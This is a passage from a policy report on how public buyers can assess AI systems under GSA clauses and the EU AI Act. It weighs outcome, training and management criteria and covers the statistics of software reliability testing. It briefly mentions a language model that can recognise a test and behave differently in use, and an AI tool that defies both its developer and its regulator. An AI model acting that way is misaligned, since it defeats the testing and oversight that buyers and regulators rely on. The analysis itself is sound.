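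- It can require more evidence or more tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
- It gets access to the trained model, including its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after every other reasonable means of checking has proved insufficient.

A certificate therefore doesn't show that the notified body has tested the system itself, because a body that finds the provider's test reports convincing doesn't have to run its own tests. GSA's clause, by contrast, lets the government test without first finding fault with the vendor's evidence.

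For products under Annex I, Regulation 2026/1744 keeps the same powers over data, tests and models, but clarifies that adding high-risk AI does not alone require a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer may still choose it, provided that it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. Standards therefore help determine both the assessor and the content of the assessment. Since the only AI Act standard known to have been cited concerns quality management, neither this self-assessment route nor the one for biometric systems seems to be available yet.

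When one company has made both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office takes charge of any third-party assessment that Article 43 requires and entrusts the work to notified bodies. This arrangement excludes products under Annex I, so it will mostly concern biometric systems.

### Clearing the benefits assistant

Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. An assistant that explains the published rules probably falls outside this description. It would come much closer if it asked for a claimant's rent and income and then told them whether they qualified. The Commission has been writing guidelines on such questions, including the role of human oversight, but they were still a draft when Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) described them in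 June.

The classification depends on the assistant's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A vendor can avoid the high-risk classification by describing the assistant as a guide to the rules and telling customers not to use it for anything else. The vendor would then have to do little more for users under the Act than tell them they are dealing with an AI system.

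If the agency buys the guide and later uses it to screen claims, the agency becomes the provider under Article 25, with all the duties listed above. The original vendor must normally supply documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. However, Regulation 2026/1744 releases a vendor from this obligation if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The agency would then have to show that the product complies without the vendor's help, so it should decide how it will use the product before signing the contract.

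If the vendor sells the assistant for checking eligibility from the start, it follows Annex VI. The vendor lists the ways the assistant could mislead claimants, tests it on its own questions and finds, say, that caseworkers mark 93% of the answers correct. That exceeds the 90% pass mark the vendor had set, so the vendor declares the result, completes the internal check, signs the declaration and registers the system, all without a notified body. At the same error rate, the assistant would get 70 of the agency's 1,000 held-back questions wrong, but the sample outcome clause allows at most 20.

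The agency, as a public deployer, must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use and register that use. A market surveillance authority, which polices products after they go on sale, can demand the documentation and the training data. This authority is normally a national body, but it is the AI Office if the vendor also developed the underlying model.

A later update requires a new assessment only if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and that it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A vendor that documented its planned model updates in advance might therefore deliver a noticeably different assistant without a new assessment. The agency's contract can still require a retest.

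A small firm building on someone else's model gets more help from the Act than from GSA's clause. Article 25 requires the model's supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance it will give so that the firm can comply fully. Regulation 2026/1744 names AI models and excludes suppliers of general-purpose models from the exemption for free, open-source components. The firm may have little leverage over the terms of the agreement, but the supplier cannot refuse to make one.

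### Presumption of conformity

A provider may prove compliance with the Act in any way that works. Following a harmonised standard is usually easier, because it creates a legal presumption that the provider complies with the requirements the standard covers. In a reply published by the European Ombudsman, the Commission describes manufacturers that rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant" with the law in question. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) more cautiously explains that the provider must still comply, but the burden of evidence shifts, so the provider can point to an accepted method instead of defending its own in detail.

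The European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. CEN and CENELEC write the standards, and the Commission decides whether to cite them. Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to articles of the Act, and the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements mapped there.

The first standard was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to the regulatory database Digital Policy Alert, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links it mainly to Article 17. The standard does not replace those for Articles 9 to 15, so a vendor that follows it perfectly must still show by other means that its data are suitable and its product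 is accurate.

The Commission's standardisation request describes a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17. The 2026 amendments, however, describe a broader presumption that also covers providers' obligations, and CEN-CENELEC presents the new standard as a clearer route to showing compliance with Article 17.

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 has the chapters one would expect of a management criterion: responsibilities, staff competence, design, data management, suppliers, changes and incidents. It requires providers to plan how they will verify the system, but lets them set their own quality objectives. It also defines verification broadly enough to include a review of documents.

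In ISO 9001, quality includes meeting customers' expectations. The draft of EN 18286 narrows it to meeting the regulatory requirements. This matches what the European Commission wanted. Its *General FAQ* explains that it requested a new standard specifically focused on compliance with the AI Act. An EN 18286 certificate would therefore not show the benefits agency whether the vendor is good at delivering what the agency asked for.

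Standards on risk management, data quality, bias, and accuracy and robustness are separate projects. The risk management standard, prEN 18228, was still an unpublished draft in October 2025. Based on published records, the Commission had not cited any of these standards by early December 2026. Even once cited, a standard on accuracy may specify how to measure and report errors without setting a limit on them.

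### Should a general standard set thresholds?

Bisconti and Galisai do not think a single error limit should apply to all AI systems. They argue that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that the tolerable error rate depends on the rest of that system. A rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation could be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients, so a shared limit would be too lax for diagnosis or needlessly strict for moderation.

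They propose two layers instead. General standards would set out how to manage risks, which families of tests to run and how to record the evidence. Sector standards would add the numerical thresholds. For example, a general robustness standard might define a test of how well a model performs on unfamiliar inputs, and a clinical standard would use that test and add the minimum share of sick patients the model must detect. A railway standard could reuse the same test with different thresholds, so laboratories would not need new tools for each sector.

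The general layer can be specific. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, Bisconti and Galisai would count a result as reproducible if the measurement is stable, even if the outputs are not identical. A laboratory would first measure the model under fixed settings, then vary the conditions in a controlled way and report how much the score changed. Providers would have to supply confidence intervals and a test environment that outsiders could run.

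They also concede that the tests are immature. Benchmarks often reward superficial patterns, and a slight change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Bias and manipulation depend on context, so a single score is misleading. A threshold based on a bad test would give false assurance in any sector. The layered scheme also requires authorities to cooperate, since the sector's regulator and the digital regulator could each assume that the other was checking a given risk.

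A more serious objection, at least for public buyers, is that the second layer may never get written. Medicine has regulators and an established practice of measuring diagnostic tools, but benefits offices have nothing comparable for assistants that answer questions. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and sector law together, but only for the product laws in Annex I, and public benefits are in Annex III. Unless another body writes the second layer, general standards will specify how the vendor should test the assistant, and the agency will have to decide what score is good enough.

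Setting numerical thresholds also raises the question of who should choose them. An error limit for a benefits system is partly a judgement about how many claimants may be wrongly turned away, and standards committees are not elected. Their work has drawn scrutiny even without thresholds. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to ensure that this work becomes more open. Leaving thresholds to sector bodies would give the decision to people who know the field better, but it would not settle who should have the authority to make it.

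### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for the language model underlying an assistant, and they began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document its training and testing for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model about its capabilities and limits, and publish a summary of the training content. These requirements concern disclosure and do not prescribe a training method.

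Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but the Act sets no fixed pass mark. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft or tampering.

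Developers can use a Code of Practice to show that they comply. Much of its safety chapter consists of management criteria. Under Commitment 8, for example, a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently assuring risks, and give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a detailed checklist for doing so. Signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. The Code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it creates no presumption of conformity.

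Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties and test models itself. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through its ordinary interface or, if necessary, to its source code. This is a stronger check than anything in Annex VI, but it targets different dangers, such as help with weapons or large-scale cyberattacks, so a benefits agency would learn little from it about deadlines.

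### Model clauses for public buyers

Public buyers in the EU can also use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which procurement specialists prepared with the Commission's support and updated in March 2025. The full version, for high-risk systems, turns the Act's main requirements, from risk management to accuracy, into duties that the supplier owes the buyer. A lighter version is for other systems.

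This helps with several of the gaps above. The agency can use the clauses before December 2027, and it can apply the full version to its benefits assistant even if the Act would not class the assistant as high-risk. The clauses also give the buyer documentation and a right to audit, which the Act largely reserves for authorities and notified bodies.

The clauses leave the buyer and the supplier to fill in the required accuracy and the metric in an annex. If they copy the Act's wording or the supplier's brochure, the agency is no better off. The clauses also leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main agreement. The benefits agency could write its limit of 20 errors in 1,000 questions into the annex, but it would also need a term in the main agreement that lets it refuse delivery if the assistant exceeds that limit.

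## The case for each kind of criterion

GSA's clause and the EU AI Act both combine requirements on what a system does with requirements on how the vendor works. Scholars have argued for decades about which kind of rule works better, mostly for factories, food and transport, and many of their arguments have carried over to AI. Most of this work concerns regulators, who write rules for a whole industry. Some of the arguments are weaker or stronger for an agency that buys one assistant for one purpose.

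### Outcome criteria

The argument for outcome criteria has three premises:

1. An agency buys a system for what the system does. Claimants need correct deadlines, and it makes no difference to them how the developer trained the model.
2. The vendor knows more than the agency about how to reach a given result, and it has a reason to look for the cheapest way.
3. Techniques change faster than contracts. A limit of 20 errors in 1,000 answers would still make sense if the developer replaced RLHF with something better, but a clause requiring RLHF would stand in the way.

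The agency should therefore set the result and leave the method to the vendor.

US presidents have long favoured outcome-based rules, at least on paper. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 (1993) directs agencies to write regulations that specify performance objectives instead of behaviour wherever feasible, and President Bush kept the order. OMB's 2020 guidance on regulating AI again encouraged performance-based rules that favour no particular technology, and its M-25-22 takes the same approach to buying AI. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Nash, 2003) traces performance-based rules back to the Code of Hammurabi, which required builders to make a house's walls solid but left the method to them.

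Coglianese and Nash summarised a 2002 workshop in Washington, where Harvard's Regulatory Policy Program brought together academics and officials from a dozen agencies. Besides the usual points about cost and flexibility, some participants argued that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf" for uncertainty, because nobody may have examined how much safety the prescribed method delivers. For example, the agency can't tell from the sample training clause for the benefits assistant whether to expect 20 or 200 wrong answers in 1,000. To write an outcome criterion, the agency has to decide how many wrong answers it can accept.

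The workshop also discussed how precise a performance standard should be. A railway rule could require that plants beside the track not create a fire hazard or block visibility, or that they stay at least three feet away. An inspector can check the three-foot rule with a tape measure, but a railway could obey it and still have a bush hiding a signal on a bend, which the vaguer rule would forbid. The federal truth-seeking principle resembles the vaguer rule, and the limit of 20 errors resembles the three-foot rule.

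There is little evidence that performance standards work better than the alternatives. Several participants thought them preferable in the vast majority of situations, but Coglianese and Nash searched the literature, asked colleagues around the world, and found no systematic study comparing the two approaches. More than a decade later, in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, Cary Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of these standards "largely theoretical, even conjectural". The long US preference for performance standards shows that officials find the argument for them persuasive, but this is weaker support than a record of good results.

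Coglianese describes the pitfall of tunnel vision, where a regulator measures one goal and firms meet it at the expense of another. US regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Manufacturers complied, but many adults couldn't open the containers either, so they left them open and exposed children to poisoning again. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered both child resistance and ease of use for adults. Early airbag rules had a similar flaw because the test used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that passed it put children and smaller adults at additional risk.

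In the same way, a vendor could meet the limit on wrong answers with an assistant that quotes the regulations word for word. The answers would be accurate, but many claimants would not understand them. The agency could add a test of whether claimants understand the answers, but only if it thought of the problem.

### Licensed private regulators

An outcome criterion also needs someone who can measure the outcome, and governments often lack the expertise. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that they license private companies to do most of the work. Hadfield is a legal scholar who was advising OpenAI at the time, and Clark is a founder of Anthropic. Their scheme works as follows:

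1. The government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. Private regulators apply for licences by showing that their methods achieve that outcome.
3. The government requires every company in the field to buy the services of a licensed regulator. The company chooses which one and can switch later.
4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and penalises violations. It might, for example, analyse data from the cars to detect risky driving.
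5. The government checks the results and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, since the licence is supposed to guarantee that each of them achieves the public goal. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will draw talent and investment into tools for checking AI, which they don't expect the public sector to build. The government would also have less work, because it might have to supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

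The scheme still lets private regulators use process criteria. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven such regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the tool in use, and one asks jury-like panels to judge test cases. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts. A developer could then face detailed rules about its training data even though its government had set only an outcome.

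Hadfield and Clark also object to management-based rules on democratic grounds. They think elected governments should decide how much harm to accept from a technology, since that is a political choice. They criticised the draft AI Act for requiring companies to manage risk without saying what level of risk is acceptable, which in practice left much of the decision to technical standards bodies. The adopted Act is open to the same criticism, since it still requires "appropriate" accuracy.

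The proposal's obvious weakness is that companies would pay their own regulators, who could win business by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark recognise this danger and point to the credit rating agencies, which escaped both government oversight and liability for their errors before the 2008 financial crisis, and to the US aviation regulator's underfunded oversight before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Their remedy is for governments to monitor results and revoke regulators' licences, so the scheme depends on how well governments can measure outcomes. They would also let governments state an outcome as a principle, such as a "reasonably low incidence of accidents", and a regulator accused of leniency could dispute what counts as reasonable.

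A purchasing agency could use a small version of the idea without new legislation. It could set the error limit itself, approve several independent testing companies and let each vendor choose among them. To keep the testers honest, it would need to repeat some of their tests.

### Training criteria

The case for training criteria starts from the limits of testing. A test covers a sample of situations, and people will use a general-purpose model in many others. Hadfield and Clark themselves note that the engineers who develop a large language model cannot anticipate and test all its uses. In an untested situation, the model's behaviour depends on what it learned in training. A buyer who knows what the developer trained the model to value would therefore have some evidence of how it will behave there.

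Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules in *Leashes, not guardrails*, but they give a medical example that supports this argument. A model for detecting abnormalities in chest X-rays might learn to classify the images by the timestamps in the corners instead of anything in the patient's chest. If the timestamps correlated with illness in one hospital's records, the model could score well on other scans from that hospital and fail elsewhere. One possible remedy is to record where radiologists look when they read a scan and use this in training to guide the model towards the same features. A buyer who knew whether the developer had done this would have some evidence about how the model reaches its answers, which a high test score does not provide.

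A buyer could also learn from a published constitution what the developer intended. Coglianese and Crum distinguish three ways an AI tool can come to conflict with a regulator's goals. The company may have bad goals that the tool follows, it may have acceptable goals that it failed to convey in training, or the tool may defy both the company and the regulator. If the benefits assistant kept discouraging claimants from appealing against decisions, its answers could be identical in all three cases, but the agency would want to respond differently to each. If the constitution included an instruction to be frank about people's rights, the agency would have some reason to suspect a training failure, and a text to hold the vendor to. If the instruction was instead to keep public spending down, the agency would have found the cause.

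But hardly anyone seems to want governments to mandate a specific training method. OpenAI's Model Spec leaves the method open, the AI Act names no training technique, and OMB accepts any answer to its questions about training. Coglianese and Crum would have regulators ask whether a company's goals are suitable and whether it has built them into training, for instance through the loss function, which measures a model's errors during training. They would have companies consider using human experts in training and explain their decision, but wouldn't require them to use experts, partly because doing so is expensive and does not always work.

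What people actually want is therefore milder than a training criterion. They want developers to publish what a model is supposed to do and to account for how they trained it. This is mostly a disclosure requirement, but it includes a management criterion where the company must also give reasons for its choices.

Prescribing a method can backfire. Coglianese and Crum discuss a rule that would ban developers from using any data on race. A model could still learn to discriminate from other data that correlate with race, such as postcodes, and without data on race the developer might be unable to find and correct the problem.

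Engineers prescribe methods in some fields. According to Coglianese and Nash, a design standard might be preferable where the risk is high and existing technologies are known to work well. Regulators can add an equivalency clause, which lets a firm use another method if it shows comparable results. A contract could do the same by requiring RLHF with caseworkers among the raters "or a method of equal effect". The vendor would then have to measure the effect, so the agency would again rely on testing. The case for a training criterion is stronger where the agency cannot measure the effect but has good reason to trust the method. Researchers have begun to test whether constitutions deserve that trust.

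### Management criteria

Coglianese and Crum argue for management-based regulation because general-purpose AI has an enormous range of uses, which create equally varied problems. A regulator would have to foresee uses that surprise even the developers before prescribing a design, and identify each problem and find a way to measure it before setting performance levels. Companies are usually better placed to foresee uses and to identify and measure problems, if they have the right incentives, so the law should require them to look for risks, write a plan, act on it and keep checking whether it works.

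Coglianese and Crum do not think any tool works everywhere. They would combine several, depending on the conditions:

| Regulatory tool | Where it fits | Difficulty with general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rules | One solution suits every firm, and the technology is fairly stable | Designs, data and uses vary too much and keep changing |
| Performance standards | The problem is well defined, and the regulator can measure it | Nobody can list every problem in advance |
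| Disclosure requirements | Firms report the results of common tests, and readers can understand them | Firms can game the tests, and model cards are often too technical for the public |
| Liability (making firms pay for harm) | The regulator cannot tell in advance what will go wrong | It applies only after the harm, and the cause may be hard to prove |
| Management-based rules | Firms vary widely and know their own risks best | Firms may only go through the motions unless someone audits them |

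The second row has an exception that matters for procurement. Coglianese and Crum accept that performance standards can work when someone adapts a general-purpose model to a single, well-defined function, such as checking legal citations. The difficulties return when the function expands. In their example, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and then lets it answer questions about life-threatening allergies, which the original standard did not cover.

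A regulator has to deal with everything people might do with a language model, but the benefits agency knows what it wants the assistant for. Coglianese and Crum's objection to performance standards therefore has much less force against the agency's limit on wrong deadlines. It still applies to the questions claimants will ask outside the assistant's main task. For example, someone may describe an abusive partner or say they have stopped eating to pay the rent. The agency could write test questions for the cases it had thought of, and a management criterion would oblige the vendor to keep looking for others.

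Coglianese and Crum give the example of a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road at night 5.6 seconds before hitting her, but failed to classify her correctly. They suggest that a regulator or auditor reviewing the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. This is speculation, and a rule requiring the car to pass a night-time test might have worked as well, though whoever wrote the rule would have had to think of that test first.

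### The evidence from food and chemicals

Coglianese and Lazer expect management-based rules to do relatively well where firms differ widely and regulators find it hard to monitor the results. The meat industry met both conditions. Inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly, so the Department of Agriculture turned to the planning rules described earlier. In chemical safety, the difficulty was that major accidents are too rare to serve as a routine measure of each plant's safety. Eight years after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, the US workplace safety regulator required sites that handle dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. The same rule covers drug makers, oil companies and public wastewater plants, which would be hard to govern with one set of designs.

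Coglianese and Lazer also expect managers to find rules that they wrote themselves more reasonable, and therefore to follow them more willingly.

Private buyers have used management criteria too. In 1999 Ford began requiring its suppliers to be certified to ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems. Under the standard, a company sets its own environmental goals and monitors its progress, but this does not guarantee any particular level of performance.

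The best evidence in this literature comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 US states adopted laws that required plants to review how they used toxic chemicals and to set their own goals and procedures for reducing the risk. The laws did not prescribe techniques or limit emissions. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time. Plants subject to the laws reduced their total toxic releases by more pounds than the others did, and they were more likely to cut pollution at its source by changing how they worked instead of treating the waste afterwards.

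Bennear compared changes over time, so the result does not simply reflect some states having cleaner plants to begin with. It is harder to rule out that the states that passed these laws were already becoming less tolerant of pollution in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases to a federal inventory, so some of the fall could be a change in reporting. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds strong evidence that state pollution-prevention programmes and a 1990 federal law could affect how much plants pollute. For food, Coglianese and Crum cite research that found fewer foodborne illnesses after planning rules took effect.

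These results show that management-based rules can work, but a measurable effect may still be modest. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can produce improvements, but probably not ones "significant or reliable enough" to make the strategies the mainstay of environmental protection. They also describe research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, where managers ranged from "true believers", who invested beyond what the law required, to "laggards", who resisted even their basic duties. A duty to plan presumably achieves less at a laggard's mill. A government buyer has an advantage over a regulator here because it can choose its vendor.

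Cary Coglianese co-wrote both this cautious verdict and the much more enthusiastic one on AI. The two are compatible because environmental regulators often have a good alternative to management-based rules: they can measure what leaves a chimney and set a limit. Coglianese and Crum favour management-based rules for general-purpose AI largely because they expect the alternatives to work badly. If tests of AI systems turned out to be good, their argument would be much weaker.

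It is also unclear how far the evidence on pollution applies to AI. Bennear could judge the planning laws because the plants reported their releases in pounds. An agency has no comparable figure for all the ways an assistant might mislead claimants, so it would find it much harder to tell whether a vendor's risk reviews were working.

Coglianese and Crum accept that companies may produce plans for show, and they want regulators or independent auditors to check the plans. They would also allow some prescriptive rules alongside the management duties. For example, a regulator could require a chatbot to provide crisis line details when someone asks how to harm themselves. This partly answers Hadfield and Clark's democratic objection, since the government would decide the cases it understands well enough. For everything else, the company would first judge how much risk is acceptable, and the regulator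 could challenge that judgement only through the plan.

### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about who should decide how much risk the public bears, and evidence cannot settle that. But much of it comes down to four questions of fact:

1. How much can tests prove? If 1,000 questions give a good picture of how an assistant will treat claimants, the agency needs little other evidence. If the worst failures are rare or unforeseen, it has more reason to look at training and management.
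2. Does the way a developer trains a model predict how the model behaves? A training criterion is worth having only if models trained by the required method reliably behave better, including in situations that nobody has tested.
3. How easily can vendors game the tests? The easier it is, the less an outcome criterion protects claimants.
4. Can a buyer check what a vendor claims about its training and management? The agency would need to confirm that the developer really trained the delivered model in the way it describes, and to tell a risk register that staff use from one that they wrote for the auditor.

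## How much testing can prove: lessons from software assurance

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor doesn't tune the assistant to the test, keeps true records, and wants claimants to get correct answers. The agency still has to decide how far it can rely on a good test result, and whether evidence about the vendor's methods adds much. Engineers who certify software for aircraft, power stations and medical devices have faced both problems for decades. They can calculate quite precisely what a test shows, but they have had far less success working out how much confidence good development practice justifies.

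### What a clean test shows

Imagine that the agency puts *n* questions to the assistant and caseworkers find no wrong answers. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant gets a randomly chosen question wrong. The chance of one right answer is 1 − *p*, so the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives:

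*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For large *n* it is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table applies this limit to an assistant that answers a million queries, assuming a caseworker needs two minutes to mark each answer.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in a million queries that the test cannot rule out | Marking time |
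|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 | 33 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100 hours |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10,000 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 100,000 hours |

The last row amounts to almost 60 years of work for one caseworker. A single wrong answer also weakens the result by raising the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

The sample outcome clause is much less demanding, because it allows 20 wrong answers in 1,000. If an assistant just passes, the 95% upper limit on its true error rate is about 2.9%. The vendor also takes a risk, because an assistant with a true error rate of exactly 2% would fail the test more than 40% of the time. A careful vendor would therefore want a true rate of about 1.4% before bidding. A test of 1,000 questions is large enough to tell a fairly good assistant from a poor one, but too small for errors that should almost never happen, such as telling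 someone who faces eviction tomorrow that no emergency help exists.

### When the calculation holds

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The test questions are a random sample of what claimants will ask.
- Each question is a separate trial. Thirty rewordings of 100 questions are worth less than 3,000 different ones.
- The caseworkers recognise every wrong answer.
- The agency deploys the version it tested, and that version behaves in use as it did under test, which is not guaranteed with a language model that can recognise a test.

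The most important assumption is that test queries resemble real ones. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) stresses that a program is reliable only in a particular environment. The same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and engineers then had no method for converting a result from one environment to another. Caseworkers who write test questions for a benefits assistant tend to write tidy ones, while claimants leave out relevant circumstances or ask about two benefits at once. If a tenth of real queries are of a kind missing from the test, and the assistant gets half of those wrong, those errors alone will make 5% of all its answers wrong, however many tests it has passed.

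*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* argues that statistical methods rest on unwarranted assumptions about software and produce over-optimistic failure rates. That is a good reason to distrust a low failure rate that a vendor has calculated from tests. Even if every assumption holds, tests should not be relied on to rule out very rare failures, because 3,000 clean tests cannot establish a failure rate below about one in 1,000.

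### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of a critical aircraft system to occur less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

An assessor with no prior opinion who watches a program run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, the assessor would need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

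An assessor could do less testing by starting with a very strong belief in the program's reliability. Someone who wants even odds that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but is willing to test it for only 1,000 hours, must more or less believe in those odds before the test begins.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate how far evidence about a developer's methods can justify such a belief. Suppose a development method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier view of it. The expected chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. The 11/12 figure is probably too high, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs. A good track record combined with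 clean tests justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Finding and fixing faults improves reliability less and less as testing goes on, because testers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

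Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight and calculate how long testers would wait to see it fail once. The wait is more than a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure would be too few for a satisfactory estimate.

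Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process them quickly. For a system that acts once a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time drops to 16 days. The benefits assistant partly fits this description, since the agency could run many copies at once and put a year's queries through them in a day or so, but marking the answers would be difficult.

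Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe the same shift in other software in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper. Cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct. For an assistant, the oracle could be a second language model that marks millions of answers. But if both models have learned the same outdated rule, the second will pass that error every time.

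None of this sets a single limit for all software. Other writers often attribute a hard limit of around one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands to Littlewood and Strigini, who deny having set one. What testing can support depends on the system and on how much evidence the assessor can collect. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. Measurement is practical for a benefits assistant's ordinary errors, so the agency would be wrong to skip it just because testing can't rule out the rarest failures.

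### How aviation and security responded

Aviation regulators could not measure the reliability they wanted, so they specified the work that developers should do. Their main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, was published in 2011 and has five levels based on how dangerous a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would not affect the aircraft's operation or safety. A developer has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B, 62 at level C, 26 at level D and none at level E. The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it, reviewing designs and controlling changes.

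Some of the objectives concern structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also produce every possible outcome of each decision. Level A adds "modified condition/decision coverage", which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose a program pays a benefit if the claimant lives in the country and has savings below a limit. Two tests would satisfy level B, one in which the program pays and one in which it refuses. Level A needs three: a resident with low savings, a non-resident with low savings, and a resident with high savings. The extra test would catch the error if a programmer had forgotten to check savings.

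Coverage is evidence that every part of the program has been tested. It does not give a failure rate, and DO-178C warns engineers not to infer one from a software level. Littlewood and Strigini criticised an earlier version of the standard on this point, arguing that regulators needed a very low failure probability, could not prove it, and so adopted a different and insufficient method of certification. They report that some people called this account a caricature.

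Governments that buy security products took a similar approach with the Common Criteria, an international scheme dating from the 1990s. A government agency or other user can write a "protection profile", which lists the security features a type of product should have and how much assurance it needs. Accredited evaluators then examine the product. The scheme has seven levels of assurance, and higher ones require more design documents, more testing and tighter control of the development environment. The top three also require formal specifications, written in mathematical notation. In 2007 commercial products other than smartcards rarely went above level 4.

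### Does following the process reduce failures?

Both schemes assume that more rigorous work produces software that fails less often. McDermid's 2001 paper *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* examines how far anyone can show that risk varies with the level of rigour, and discusses the advantages of relying on evidence about the product itself. In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly describe the usual practice as showing that software is fit for use mainly by appeal to the standards, with test results and other evidence in support.

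The fullest version of this criticism is *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee accepts that a better process can lead to better software, but finds the correlation too weak to serve as evidence that a given program is dependable. A factory can judge a batch of bolts from a sample because the bolts are nearly identical, but software developers rarely make the same thing twice, and even an organisation with an excellent process can produce a seriously flawed program. Some certification schemes imply that following their most rigorous process gives confidence that software will fail less than once in a billion hours, a claim the committee says has "no scientific basis".

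Its evidence on security counts fairly strongly against Common Criteria evaluation. Microsoft spent many millions of dollars having Windows 2000 evaluated at level 4 of the Criteria, but the product continued to have large numbers of vulnerabilities. For Windows Server 2003, the company added practical steps during development, such as modelling likely attacks and scanning the code automatically for errors. Even before its evaluation, the newer system had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities. This comparison covers only two versions of one company's product, and a committee member had taken part in the work at Microsoft. But the committee also found no evidence in wider data that evaluated products had fewer vulnerabilities than others.

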